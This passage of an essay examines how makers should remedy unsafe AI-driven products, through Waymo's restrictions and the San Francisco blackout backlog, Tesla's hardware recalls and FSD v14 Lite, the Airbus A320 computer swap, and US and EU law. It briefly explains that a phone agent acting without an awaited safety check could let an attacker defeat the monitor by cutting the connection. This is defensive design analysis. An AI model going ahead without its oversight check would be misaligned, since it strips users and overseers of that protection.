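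The restrictions made trips slower for Waymo's riders. Rides on city streets continued during the May pause, but SFist (2026) reported that riders could not take a freeway route to San Francisco airport over a holiday weekend. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips before the cars could use freeways.

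A narrower restriction takes less away from users, but the maker has to know exactly where the danger lies. Waymo issued an earlier recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. NHTSA (2026) recorded the changes as an "interim remedy" in its letter on that recall and told Waymo that it still had to describe a final one. A month later, according to SFist, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. Unlike a freeway ban, which requires only a map of the freeways, weather limits work only if someone predicts where the water will be.

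### How remote checking works

With remote checking, users keep the function. The device first has to detect that a decision needs a check. It sends the relevant data, waits for a verdict, and then has to make sure that the situation has not changed before it acts. The total delay is

*L* = *D*/*B* + *r* + *q* + *c*

where *D* is the amount of data, *B* the upload speed, *r* the network's round-trip time, *q* the wait for a free checker and *c* the time the check takes. A phone that sends a screenshot of half a megabyte at 10 megabits a second needs 0.4 seconds for the upload. On a crowded network at 1 megabit a second, it needs 4.

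For a phone agent, this delay may not matter, since MobileGrail was hardly faster on the phone than the cloud model was.

A fast vehicle has much less time. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres during a 100-millisecond round trip, before counting the upload, the queue or the check. That delay is acceptable for choosing a lane half a kilometre ahead, but three metres can decide whether emergency braking prevents a crash. If the connection drops for two seconds, the car covers 60 metres, and if a person needs five seconds to answer, it covers 150. Checks that have to trigger braking therefore belong in the car, as in the third position.

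Waymo uses people for slower decisions. Its "fleet response" agents answer questions that the driving software sends when it encounters an unusual situation, according to Aaj TV's *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports that each question comes with live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect.

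With phones, checking from elsewhere mostly affects the privacy of users, but street cameras also record passers-by who never agreed to a stranger watching them. The device can remove private details before it sends anything, but the *PAAC* test showed that this can take a lot of computation, which defeats much of the purpose of checking elsewhere.

A more basic weakness is that the device has to detect when it needs help. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone won't request help with it, and such failures were one of the two causes of Waymo's June recall. If a closure is planned, staff can compare each car's position with a list of closed roads. To catch unreported closures, the maker would have to check the camera images constantly, which requires far more data and many more checkers.

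### The San Francisco power cut

Remote checking also assumes that most devices will not need help at the same moment. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this assumption. It began at about 1:09 pm and affected around 130,000 electricity customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it also knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks.

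Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose *N* cars share *m* remote staff, each answer takes *s* minutes, and a car drives for *z* minutes between questions. When all the staff are busy, each car gets an answer only once every *Ns*/*m* minutes. It spends *z* of those minutes driving and the rest standing still:

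wait ≈ *Ns*/*m* − *z*

In an invented fleet of 800 cars, 10 staff need half a minute per answer, so *Ns*/*m* is 40 minutes. On a normal day, each car sends a question every two hours, the staff are busy about a third of the time, and cars seldom wait. If a power cut makes each car send a question every 10 minutes, the wait rises to 30 minutes and three quarters of the fleet is stopped at any moment. The company would need about 40 staff to keep up, 30 of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

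The real situation was probably worse than this formula suggests because, as a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately. Weak mobile networks can also delay each answer by slowing the upload of camera images.

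Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. A fleet that relies on remote help therefore also needs a restriction ready for when that help runs short.

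Waymo later began an update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. If this lets the cars pass dark traffic signals with fewer requests, it will ease the next backlog because the cars will make more of the decision themselves. That may be harder for a maker whose devices have no spare computing power. A maker that uses cloud computers as checkers can add computers faster than it can hire people, but cloud computers cannot help a device that has lost its connection.

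### A safe default when the connection fails

A device that depends on a remote check needs a timer and a stored response to use if no answer arrives. Both have to run on the device, though they need very little computation.

If the check doesn't arrive, a phone agent should hold the payment by default and tell the user, who loses only some time. If the agent went ahead without the check, an attacker could defeat the monitor by blocking the phone's connection.

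A car has no such harmless option. At 30 metres a second with a half-second timer, it travels 15 metres before it starts to respond, and gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes another 150 metres. Waiting at a junction for an answer is a reasonable default for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so at once block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. A better default is to clear the junction and park out of the way, which the car must be able to do by itself. If the maker saves computing power by removing that ability, the remote check becomes unsafe.

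Engineers should therefore test the default with a whole fleet offline, as well as with one device. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should go further and, after a badly handled blackout, require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

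### Lost functions and lost safety benefits

Opponents of restriction object that users lose something they paid for. Waymo's riders lost little, since they could take a slower route or another taxi. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it could restrict them without needing other owners to cooperate, and it bears much of the commercial loss. Someone who has bought a car or a home robot loses more when it is restricted, because the maker already has their money.

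The usual answer is that the loss is temporary and smaller than the harm the restriction prevents, and that the maker can compensate owners in the meantime. This is persuasive when a fix is coming. Waymo has a strong incentive to find one because it earns more if its cars can use freeways, but the maker of a discontinued robot has no such incentive. A regulator can insist on a final remedy, as NHTSA did over the flooded roads, but only for products that recall law covers.

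Restrictions can also remove a safety benefit. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At those rates, moving a million miles of rides from Waymo to human drivers would add about 2.8 crashes.

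That estimate is probably too high for freeways, where human drivers crash less often per mile than on city streets. Many riders also stayed with Waymo and took a longer route. And cars with a good average record can still endanger road workers if they have a specific weakness around construction zones. I think the objection is strong against taking such cars off the road altogether, but weak against keeping them off freeways for a few months.

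It becomes stronger if the restriction never ends. When the fix doesn't fit on the old computer and the deadline rules out a remote check, the owner permanently loses a function they paid for. Supporters of the fifth position argue that the maker should then pay for a new computer.

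## Fifth position: replace the computer at the maker's expense

The fifth position is that the maker should install a better computer for free when a safe version of the product needs one. Some fixes do not fit on the old computer, such as MobileGrail on a phone that already runs a large agent. If the maker restricts the product instead, the buyer suffers for the maker's mistake.

The maker also chose the hardware. A buyer can't tell from a specification sheet whether a robot's processor will have 8 milliseconds to spare in each round for a check that engineers haven't designed yet. The maker can judge this much better, but it saves money by leaving as little spare capacity as possible. If it had to pay for new computers later, it would have a reason to leave more.

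Two large recalls outside AI give some idea of what replacement involves, because both makers had to change hardware in products that people were already using.

### Tesla's worn-out storage chips

Until March 2018, the touchscreen computer in many Tesla Model S and Model X cars stored its data on an 8 GB flash memory chip. Flash memory wears out as the computer erases and rewrites it, and this chip was rated for 3,000 cycles. At 1.4 cycles a day, it would last about 2,140 days (3,000 ÷ 1.4), or just under six years. When NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla for a recall, it pointed out that the average car on US roads was about 12 years old. When the chip failed, the screen went black. The driver lost the rear-view camera and the defroster controls, and could also lose the turn signals' clicking sound.

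Tesla had already sent out updates in 2020 to deal with the symptoms. With these updates, the camera image stayed available when the chip failed, the defroster came on automatically, and most drivers got a warning one to six months before the failure. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) states that 88% of the affected cars had the updates by 22 January 2021.

Tesla argued in its reply to the regulator, *NHTSA Engineering Analysis 20-003* (2021), that there was no defect. It wrote that brakes and tyres wear out too, and that it is "economically, if not technologically, infeasible" to expect complex electronics to last as long as the car. NHTSA had tentatively judged the updates insufficient because they came without a formal recall and left some problems unfixed. Tesla still maintained that there was no defect, but agreed to recall 134,951 cars and fit each with a new board carrying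 a 64 GB chip.

Each replacement was quick. Tesla's instructions for its technicians, *Replace VCM To Upgrade 8GB eMMC* (2021), allow 1.15 hours for a Model S and 1.45 for a Model X, which comes to between 155,000 and 196,000 hours for the whole recall. But parts were scarce at first, so Tesla gave priority to the cars with the most worn chips, which it could identify because the cars send it data on chip wear. The table shows the progress recorded in NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V035* (2026). The counts include cars that turned out to need no repair.

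| By the end of | Cars remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4,485 | 3% |
| December 2021 | 41,441 | 31% |
| December 2022 | 83,562 | 62% |
| December 2023 | 103,698 | 77% |
| December 2024 | 112,637 | 83% |
| December 2025 | 117,716 | 87% |

The hardware repair therefore took almost five years to reach about the same share of cars as the updates had reached before the recall began. When NHTSA closed its investigation in May 2024, its *ODI Resume* (2024) listed 15,949 incidents but no crashes or injuries. The updates probably helped prevent crashes and injuries, since they protected most drivers while parts were scarce, but no update could restore a worn-out chip.

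Owners who wanted Tesla's newer, faster touchscreen computer still had to pay for it, though at a reduced price. So a free hardware remedy may replace only the failed part and leave the device with no more processing power for a safety model than it had before.

### The Airbus A320 flight computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus suspected one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the moving surfaces that make an aircraft pitch and roll. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, warned that solar flares could disturb these computers when they ran the latest software. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and overload the airframe.

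EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, attributes the weakness to a software update. That update was a safety measure, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss*. The remedy was to restore the previous version before the next flight.

On most aircraft, a technician carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit and uploaded the old software by cable. This was impossible on some aircraft because the flight computers could not accept new software in place or the aircraft had no equipment for sending it to them. Mechanics had to replace both computers on those aircraft, and airlines could get the replacements on loan. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware. Three days later, Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000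 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reported that the number had turned out to be lower.

These computers had enough memory and speed for the software they needed, but some of them had no way to receive it. A phone or robot could have the same problem if its update mechanism fails or its maker never built one.

By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft left to modify (Airbus, 2025). Airlines have their own mechanics, and they could not delay the work because regulators had forbidden further passenger flights without it. A car owner, by contrast, can ignore a recall letter for years. A maker of home robots should expect a pace closer to Tesla's.

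The FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that the work would take three hours and cost only $255 in labour per aircraft, or $140,250 for the roughly 550 US aircraft affected. It had no figure for parts. It also listed the expense as the airlines' and did not say how much Airbus might reimburse, so the case is a precedent for replacing computers but not clearly for doing so at the maker's expense.

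Downtime surely cost far more than labour. FlightGlobal reports that the Colombian airline Avianca cancelled about 275 flights in four days and JetBlue about 170 in one day. EasyJet and Wizz Air finished the work over the weekend without cancelling any flights.

### US recall law

US law already makes carmakers pay for safety recalls. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a maker that recalls a vehicle for a safety defect must repair it, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price minus depreciation. The owner pays nothing, but the maker chooses the remedy, which can be a software repair if that removes the defect. For an old car, a refund may even cost the maker less than a new computer, because the car has lost most of its value.

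If the maker chooses a repair and does not carry it out adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the price. Sixty days without an adequate repair normally count as evidence that the maker took too long. The sixty days cannot start before the date in the maker's recall notice, so a maker short of parts can name a later date. If the delay risks serious injury or death, the government can order the maker to find more suppliers or repair shops, provided this would reasonably speed up repairs.

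The right to a free remedy does not apply if the first buyer bought the car more than 15 years before the recall notice. Every car in the 2021 recall was within that limit, since the oldest dated from 2012. If the notice had gone out in 2028, Tesla could have charged the owners of the oldest cars for the repair.

### EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a stronger claim to compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so devices already in people's homes stay under the old rules.

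An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a lack of software updates under the maker's control counts as a defect. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose only after the sale. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, this defence fails if the defect came from an update, or the lack of one, within the maker's control.

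It is unclear how this applies to an update that would not fit on the device, and courts will have to decide. The directive, published on EUR-Lex, defines control to include having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". A maker could argue that it had no such ability because the old computer could not run the fix. The injured person could answer that the maker chose that computer and could at least have sent an update that switched off the dangerous function. A maker that lost would owe compensation for the injury, but the directive does not entitle an uninjured owner to a new computer.

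The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, does require updates, but only against security weaknesses. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to handle vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act doesn't cover cars, medical devices or certified aircraft, which have their own rules.

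An update that stops malicious websites from hijacking a phone agent might count as a security fix, but one that makes a robot keep further away from children would not. Under the passage that connects the two laws, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, a maker may be liable under the new directive if its product's lack of security updates causes damage.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to correct unsafe AI. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August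 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules may differ for some robots, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case.

A provider can comply with Article 20 by disabling the system. So the law on both sides of the Atlantic requires makers to deal with certain dangers, but generally lets them do so without replacing the computer.

### Safety defects and promised features

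A safety defect puts people at unreasonable risk, and recall law requires the maker to remove that risk. If a maker promises a feature and never delivers it, the buyer has lost money but nobody is in danger. The buyer's claim then rests on contract or consumer law, and a refund can settle it. Tesla owners who paid in advance for self-driving on Hardware 3 mostly have this kind of complaint.

The distinction matters because a maker can fix a safety problem by removing a function it promised to buyers. Suppose a company sells a home robot that lifts heavy pans, then learns that the robot cannot reliably detect children nearby. If the company disables lifting, the robot is safe and a regulator may have no reason to demand more, but the owner has lost the function that justified the price.

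Under US car law, the owner could argue that a repair is inadequate if it removes a function. The section on remedies does not define "adequate", so the argument might work for a function central to the product and fail for a minor one. Supporters of the fifth position would prefer a clear rule requiring the maker to restore the function safely or buy the product back.

Such a rule should not cover every disappointed buyer. The owner of a car that is safe to drive but will never drive itself may deserve a refund. But when parts are scarce, that owner should not get them before someone whose brakes may fail.

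### Spare capacity

Makers can avoid many replacements by selling products with spare computing capacity. Spacecraft engineers have to work this way because repair crews visit hardly any spacecraft. The design rules of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center call for flight software to leave about half of the processor time and working memory free early in the design, and about 30% at launch.

If a phone maker adopts the 30% rule and its software needs 8 GB of memory, it has to install 8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 11.4 GB, which in practice means 12 GB. The extra 4 GB would be just enough to hold MobileGrail. Memory prices vary widely, but at an assumed $10 a gigabyte, the reserve adds $40 to the cost of each phone, or $40 million for a million phones.

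Whether this pays depends on how likely the maker is to need it. Let *c* be the cost of the reserve per device and *R* the cost of replacing a computer later. Let *f* be the share of owners who bring their device in, and *q* the chance that the product will need a fix that fits only with the reserve. The reserve saves the maker money if

*c* < *q* × *f* × *R*

With *c* = $40, *R* = $300 and the 87% turnout of the Tesla recall, *q* must exceed 40 ÷ (0.87 × 300), or about 15%. On these numbers, a maker that expects one product generation in ten to need a large safety fix would not add the memory.

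The incentive is much weaker if the maker may restrict the product instead. If switching off a function costs the maker $30 per device in refunds and lost goodwill, a $40 reserve costs more than it saves, even when the fault is certain to appear. Supporters therefore want a duty to replace the computer, because a duty to make the product safe would not change what makers install.

Bandwidth is a limit as well as memory. The phone in the earlier example could write up to 40 tokens a second, or 30 with a monitor running on every token. If its maker holds back 30% of the bandwidth from the start, the maker can promise only 0.7 × 40 = 28 tokens a second, so adding the monitor later does not break the promise. This reserve requires no extra parts, but the maker has to advertise a slower phone than its competitors do.

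A robot that follows the same rule would keep 15 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond round free, while the robot in the earlier deadline example had only 8.

A larger chip could also have prevented Tesla's 2021 recall. If the computer spreads the same writing evenly over twice as many memory cells, each cell wears out half as fast, so a 16 GB chip would have lasted almost 12 years. By the same reasoning, a 64 GB chip with the same rating would have lasted about 47 years.

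The reserve may be used up before anyone needs it. If a competitor launches a better assistant while a phone has 4 GB of unused memory, the phone's maker will be tempted to fill it with its own assistant. Goddard's rules allow for growth by letting the margin shrink during development, but engineers still have to show at design reviews that enough is left. A device maker could set aside memory that only safety updates can use, and publish the amount. Without an outside check, though, the maker could label a new feature a safety update.

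A reserve also has to match a fix that nobody has designed yet. Four spare gigabytes of memory are plenty for a small classifier but don't help a driving model that needs twice the processing speed. Supporters can fairly reply that many fixes are small. The barrier filters and linear probes described earlier would fit in even a modest reserve, and the duty to replace the computer covers the fixes that don't fit.

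### Slow repairs, missing parts and waste

Opponents of replacement point out that it can leave people at risk for years. At the end of 2025, more than 17,000 cars in the Tesla recall still had no recorded repair. The best reply is that the maker can first send a partial fix or a restriction, as Tesla did with its updates, then replace the hardware as parts arrive. But an interim fix that works well gives owners less reason to book a repair and the maker less reason to hurry.

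Old parts may no longer exist. Tesla had stopped using the old touchscreen processor almost three years before the recall, but it needed only a board with different storage. A new AI computer has to work with the product's old cameras and connectors, and within its power and cooling limits. Makers don't always need the identical part. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) also lets airlines install later A320 flight computers, but only those that Airbus has approved for the aircraft. Someone has to design and test a compatible computer, and a maker is unlikely to do that for a robot that sold a few thousand units, so a refund is more realistic in that case.

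Replacement also creates waste. Tesla's technicians replaced a whole board because one chip had worn out, and had to send the old board back to the company. A maker can limit the waste by putting the computer on a separate, removable board, but it must decide to do so before it sells the product.

The cost may also discourage makers from admitting faults. Tesla disputed the defect until the end, and seven months passed between the start of NHTSA's investigation and the recall. A small company with a much larger bill relative to its sales would have even more reason to argue, and might go bankrupt before replacing anything. A regulator could require makers to insure themselves or put money aside, which would raise prices for every buyer. Supporters accept this because buyers would then see what a safe product costs when they buy it.

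Opponents can also doubt that the old computer is too weak. Engineers keep finding ways to fit better models into the same memory, so a computer that cannot run a safe model this year might run one next year, and the maker would have replaced it unnecessarily. But a maker that wants to avoid paying can always claim that a smaller model is coming, so an owner needs evidence that the smaller model will be as safe as the one that did not fit.

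## Can a larger model run safely on an old computer? Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla has tried to compress a newer driving model for Hardware 3, a car computer it launched in April 2019. Tesla installed the computer until early 2023, and about four million cars have one, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Hardware 3 runs Full Self-Driving (FSD), a package that steers, brakes and navigates while the driver supervises.

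Electrek recounts that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in 2016 that all new Teslas had the hardware for full self-driving, and soon afterwards signalled that they might need more computing power. Tesla then made the same promise for Hardware 3 and charged up to $15,000 for FSD, according to Electrek (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla confirmed HW3 can't do Unsupervised FSD* (2026) reports that Tesla also promised owners a free upgrade, but has since replaced that offer with a discounted trade-in.

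In January 2025, Musk first admitted that Hardware 3 was insufficient, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. That October, Tesla's finance chief told investors, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3" (Electrek (2025)). In April 2026, Musk told investors that the computer "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, meaning with nobody watching the road. The admission is credible because it helps the owners who are suing Tesla. It does not settle whether a compressed model can be safe on the same computer with a driver supervising.

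### Memory bandwidth

Hardware 3 has 8 GB of memory, half as much as its successor, Hardware 4, which Tesla also calls AI4. In EVwire's transcript of the April call, Musk says Hardware 3 has one eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, and he calls bandwidth "the choke point" for an autoregressive transformer. This kind of network produces its output in steps, each depending on the ones before, as a language model does when it writes.

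At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that the gap should have been only threefold. He blamed a third-party design in the chip's network controller and likened the problem to a hardware defect. He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the fault, according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla had previously said that self-driving simply needed more computing power than it expected. The new explanation shifts some of the blame to a supplier, but Musk gave no measurements to support it.

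Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement either. The table shows the source of each available figure and how much data the computer could read per camera frame if that figure is correct, assuming 30 frames a second.

| Computer | Bandwidth | Origin of the figure | Most data read per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as designed | 68 GB/s per chip | stated by Tesla in 2019 | 2.3 GB |
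| Hardware 3, effective | 28 GB/s | derived by IT之家 as one eighth of 224 | 0.9 GB |
| Hardware 4 | 224 GB/s | specification reported by IT之家 | 7.5 GB |

The two specifications fit Musk's account of the intended gap, since 224 ÷ 68 is about 3.3. The 28 GB/s figure is less certain because it assumes that Hardware 4 reaches its full rated speed. At 80% of that speed, one eighth is about 22 GB/s.

The last column is the bandwidth rule again, with frames in place of tokens:

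data per frame = memory bandwidth ÷ frames per second

For Hardware 3, this gives 28 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.93 GB. If each parameter takes one byte and the computer reads each one once per frame, the model can have at most about 930 million parameters. On Hardware 4, the limit is about 7.5 billion. Real models have to be smaller because camera images and intermediate results pass through the same memory.

Bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than the 8 GB of capacity. A 6 GB model might fit, but reading it once at 28 GB a second would take about 0.21 seconds, or more than six frames. A car at 30 metres a second covers 6.4 metres in that time. In Weng and Yun's simulator, adding about 0.2 seconds of delay to a learned driver caused collisions in most runs.

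A model that works in steps must be even smaller. If it plans a manoeuvre in ten steps and reads all its weights at each step, the limit on Hardware 3 falls to 93 million parameters.

A model that uses all of Hardware 4's bandwidth would have to read one-eighth as much data to run on Hardware 3. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data, provided the old chip can calculate efficiently with 4-bit numbers. The remaining factor of four has to come from a smaller model, fewer frames a second, or a design that uses only some of its weights for each frame. With the bandwidth Tesla stated in 2019, the total reduction would have been a factor of 3.3, and a 4-bit model with about 60% of the parameters would have fit.

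Tesla's models may not use all of Hardware 4's bandwidth, so Tesla may have needed a smaller cut. But if the fault is in the chip's circuits, no update can restore the missing bandwidth.

### FSD v14 Lite

Tesla's compressed model is FSD v14 Lite. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, described it on the April call as a distilled version of the v14 software that runs on Hardware 4. Cars with Hardware 3 had been limited to version 12.6 for more than a year. Tesla began sending them v14 Lite in late June 2026 and released it widely on 21 July, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report*.

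Elluswamy had said that the Lite version would "basically have all the features" of the full one, including starting a drive from a parked position. If it does, compression achieved a good deal on a computer that had seemed to be at its limit. The work also took time, and cars with Hardware 4 already had v14 in early November 2025. Tesla began releasing version 15 on 21 November 2026, so its engineers would have to repeat the work for the older cars to keep up.

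A list of features is weak evidence of safety, because a smaller model can perform the same manoeuvres as a larger one but make more mistakes. Owners of Hardware 3 cars have reported sudden braking for no visible reason, hesitation and stuttering brakes. Electrek suspects that the computer's limits are the cause, but a fault in training could produce the same behaviour.

Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* describes a video that an owner posted on 21 August. The car, running the later v14.1 Lite, was travelling at 32 mph on a wet, foggy road when it drove over a log without braking or swerving. The owner conceded, "I should have been paying attention," but said the car should have stopped.

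One video cannot show that compression caused the failure, since the full model might have missed the log too. Fog may also have made the log hard to see, and US regulators have been investigating how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility.

To measure how much compression degraded the model, Tesla could replay recorded drives through both models and count the scenes in which only the smaller one fails. Both models would need equivalent images, because Hardware 3 and Hardware 4 cars have different cameras. By the testing rule given earlier, Tesla would need v14 Lite to handle about 3,000 large obstacles without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

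Owners also need a comparison with version 12.6, the software that v14 Lite replaced. Even if v14 Lite is less safe than the full v14, which these cars cannot run, it could still be safer than 12.6. If it is less safe than 12.6, Tesla could make the cars safer by restoring the old software, as Airbus did with its flight computers.

### Overheating

A larger model can also overheat a computer that has enough memory and speed to run it. A driving computer that slows down from heat may miss its deadlines, so Tesla's software switches FSD off when the computer exceeds 90°C and keeps it off until the computer cools. The screen shows an alert with red hands, and the driver has to take over.

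Within two weeks of the wide release, owners were reporting this alert after installing v14 Lite. Several posted readings of 96°C from their cars' service screens, and four contacted Electrek. A few said that their computer had shut down completely and that Tesla's service staff had told them it needed replacing. Stumpf's *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers* gives 102°C as the highest reported temperature.

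However, Hardware 3 cars had shown the same alert for years before v14 Lite. Electrek writes that the usual causes are low coolant, trapped air or a clogged radiator. Stumpf notes that many owners had no trouble and that Tesla did not respond to questions. Nobody has established what caused the overheating in the summer of 2026.

*Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the damage directly to the new model, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The text is labeled "AI generated", and its main argument is that reports increased after the release.

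The timing of the failures is weak evidence that the update caused them. Tesla released the update widely in late July, when much of the northern hemisphere is hot, and people who have just installed new software are more likely to check their computer's temperature. Some computers would also have failed anyway. If a million cars installed v14 Lite and 1% of computers of this age fail every year, about 10,000 would fail in a year, or nearly 400 every two weeks, even if the update did no harm.

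The update and an ageing cooling system could also cause the fault together. A simple model of the board's temperature is

*T* = *T*c + *P* × *R*

where *T*c is the coolant temperature, *P* the computer's power use in watts and *R* the number of degrees by which each watt heats the board above the coolant. Suppose that the coolant is at 50°C, the old software uses 80 watts and *R* is 0.4. The board then runs at 50 + 32 = 82°C.

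If the new model uses 20% more power, the temperature rises to 88.4°C, still below the limit. If a clogged radiator warms the coolant to 57°C while the car runs the old software, the board reaches 89°C, also just within the limit. With both the new model and the clogged radiator, it reaches 95.4°C and FSD shuts off. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an update could trigger alerts mainly in cars with worn cooling systems, while most cars run normally.

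If that is what happened, each side is partly right. It would also mean that a maker can't test only new devices to find out whether an update will make them overheat, because the thermal margin shrinks as the cooling system ages.

### Data that would settle the cause

Tesla's staggered release offers a way to separate the effect of the software from that of the weather. For about three weeks, some cars had v14 Lite while others were still waiting for it. Tesla could compare how the number of alerts changed in each group:

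effect = (change in updated cars) − (change in waiting cars)

Suppose alerts in the updated cars rose from 2 to 5 per 1,000 hours of FSD use, and alerts in the waiting cars rose from 2 to 3 as the weather warmed. The update would account for 3 − 1 = 2 extra alerts per 1,000 hours. The comparison uses alerts per hour of FSD use because people may use a new version more often.

The two groups would have to be similar in age, climate and cooling-system condition, or Tesla would have to adjust for the differences. Coolant temperatures and repair records would show whether the extra alerts came mostly from cars with cooling faults. To find out whether the heat permanently damages computers, Tesla would have to track failure rates for months and take apart some failed boards.

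Tesla shipped v14.1 Lite partly to address the overheating, according to Electrek. That suggests a lighter workload can help, but it doesn't identify the cause, because drawing less power would also cool a computer whose radiator is clogged. If alerts fell sharply in cars whose cooling had not been repaired, owners would know that software can control the problem.

### The 2022 overheating recall

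Tesla has done this kind of investigation before. In 2022 it recalled 129,960 cars because the processor that runs the central touchscreen could overheat while the car was fast-charging or preparing to. The screen could lag or go blank, and the driver could lose the rear-view camera image and the controls for clearing the windscreen. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296* (2022) estimates that 1% of the cars had the defect.

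The first sign of the problem came in a routine heat test on 23 December 2021, when a processor slowed down to protect itself. According to Tesla's *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022), engineers then took apart processors that had overheated in customers' cars, and ran heat tests on units they had built in different ways to reproduce the suspected causes. They combined a thermal model with temperature readings from cars on the road to estimate how many cars were affected. Tesla decided on a recall on 26 April 2022. It knew of 59 warranty claims but no crashes or injuries.

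To fix the problem, Tesla began sending out an over-the-air update on 3 May that managed the processor's temperature better. Such an update normally takes 20 to 60 minutes to install, according to Tesla's owner letter, *Important Safety Recall*. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-296* (2024) shows that 116,901 cars, or 90% of the total, had the update by late July, and only 163 still lacked it by July 2024. By comparison, the storage-chip recall took almost five years to reach 87%.

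Software can sometimes correct overheating on fixed compute, as it did in 2022, when engineers found a way to keep the processor cool enough with the car's existing cooling system. This may be harder with Hardware 3, because FSD puts a heavy load on the computer for as long as the car is driving itself, sometimes for hours, and an update cannot refill the coolant or clean the radiator. If better use of the cooling system is not enough, Tesla has to reduce the workload, perhaps by using a smaller model or processing fewer frames a second, which could make the car drive worse.

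The shutdown at 90°C sensibly protects the computer and gives the driver control before the software becomes unreliable, but it depends on a driver who is ready to take over. An unsupervised car would need enough cooling to finish its journey or enough computing power in reserve to park itself.

### What Tesla has offered owners

On the April 2026 call, Musk offered FSD buyers a discounted trade-in for a car with Hardware 4. He also said owners would be able to have the computer and cameras in their existing cars replaced. He said service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would set up "micro-factories" in large cities. He gave no date or price.

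The scale of the job explains part of the delay. If installing a new driving computer and cameras takes three hours per car, more than twice as long as replacing the touchscreen board in the 2021 recall, four million cars would require 12 million hours of work. That would occupy 6,000 technicians for a year at 2,000 hours each. If only a quarter of the owners bought FSD and Tesla upgrades only their cars, 1,500 technicians could finish in the same time.

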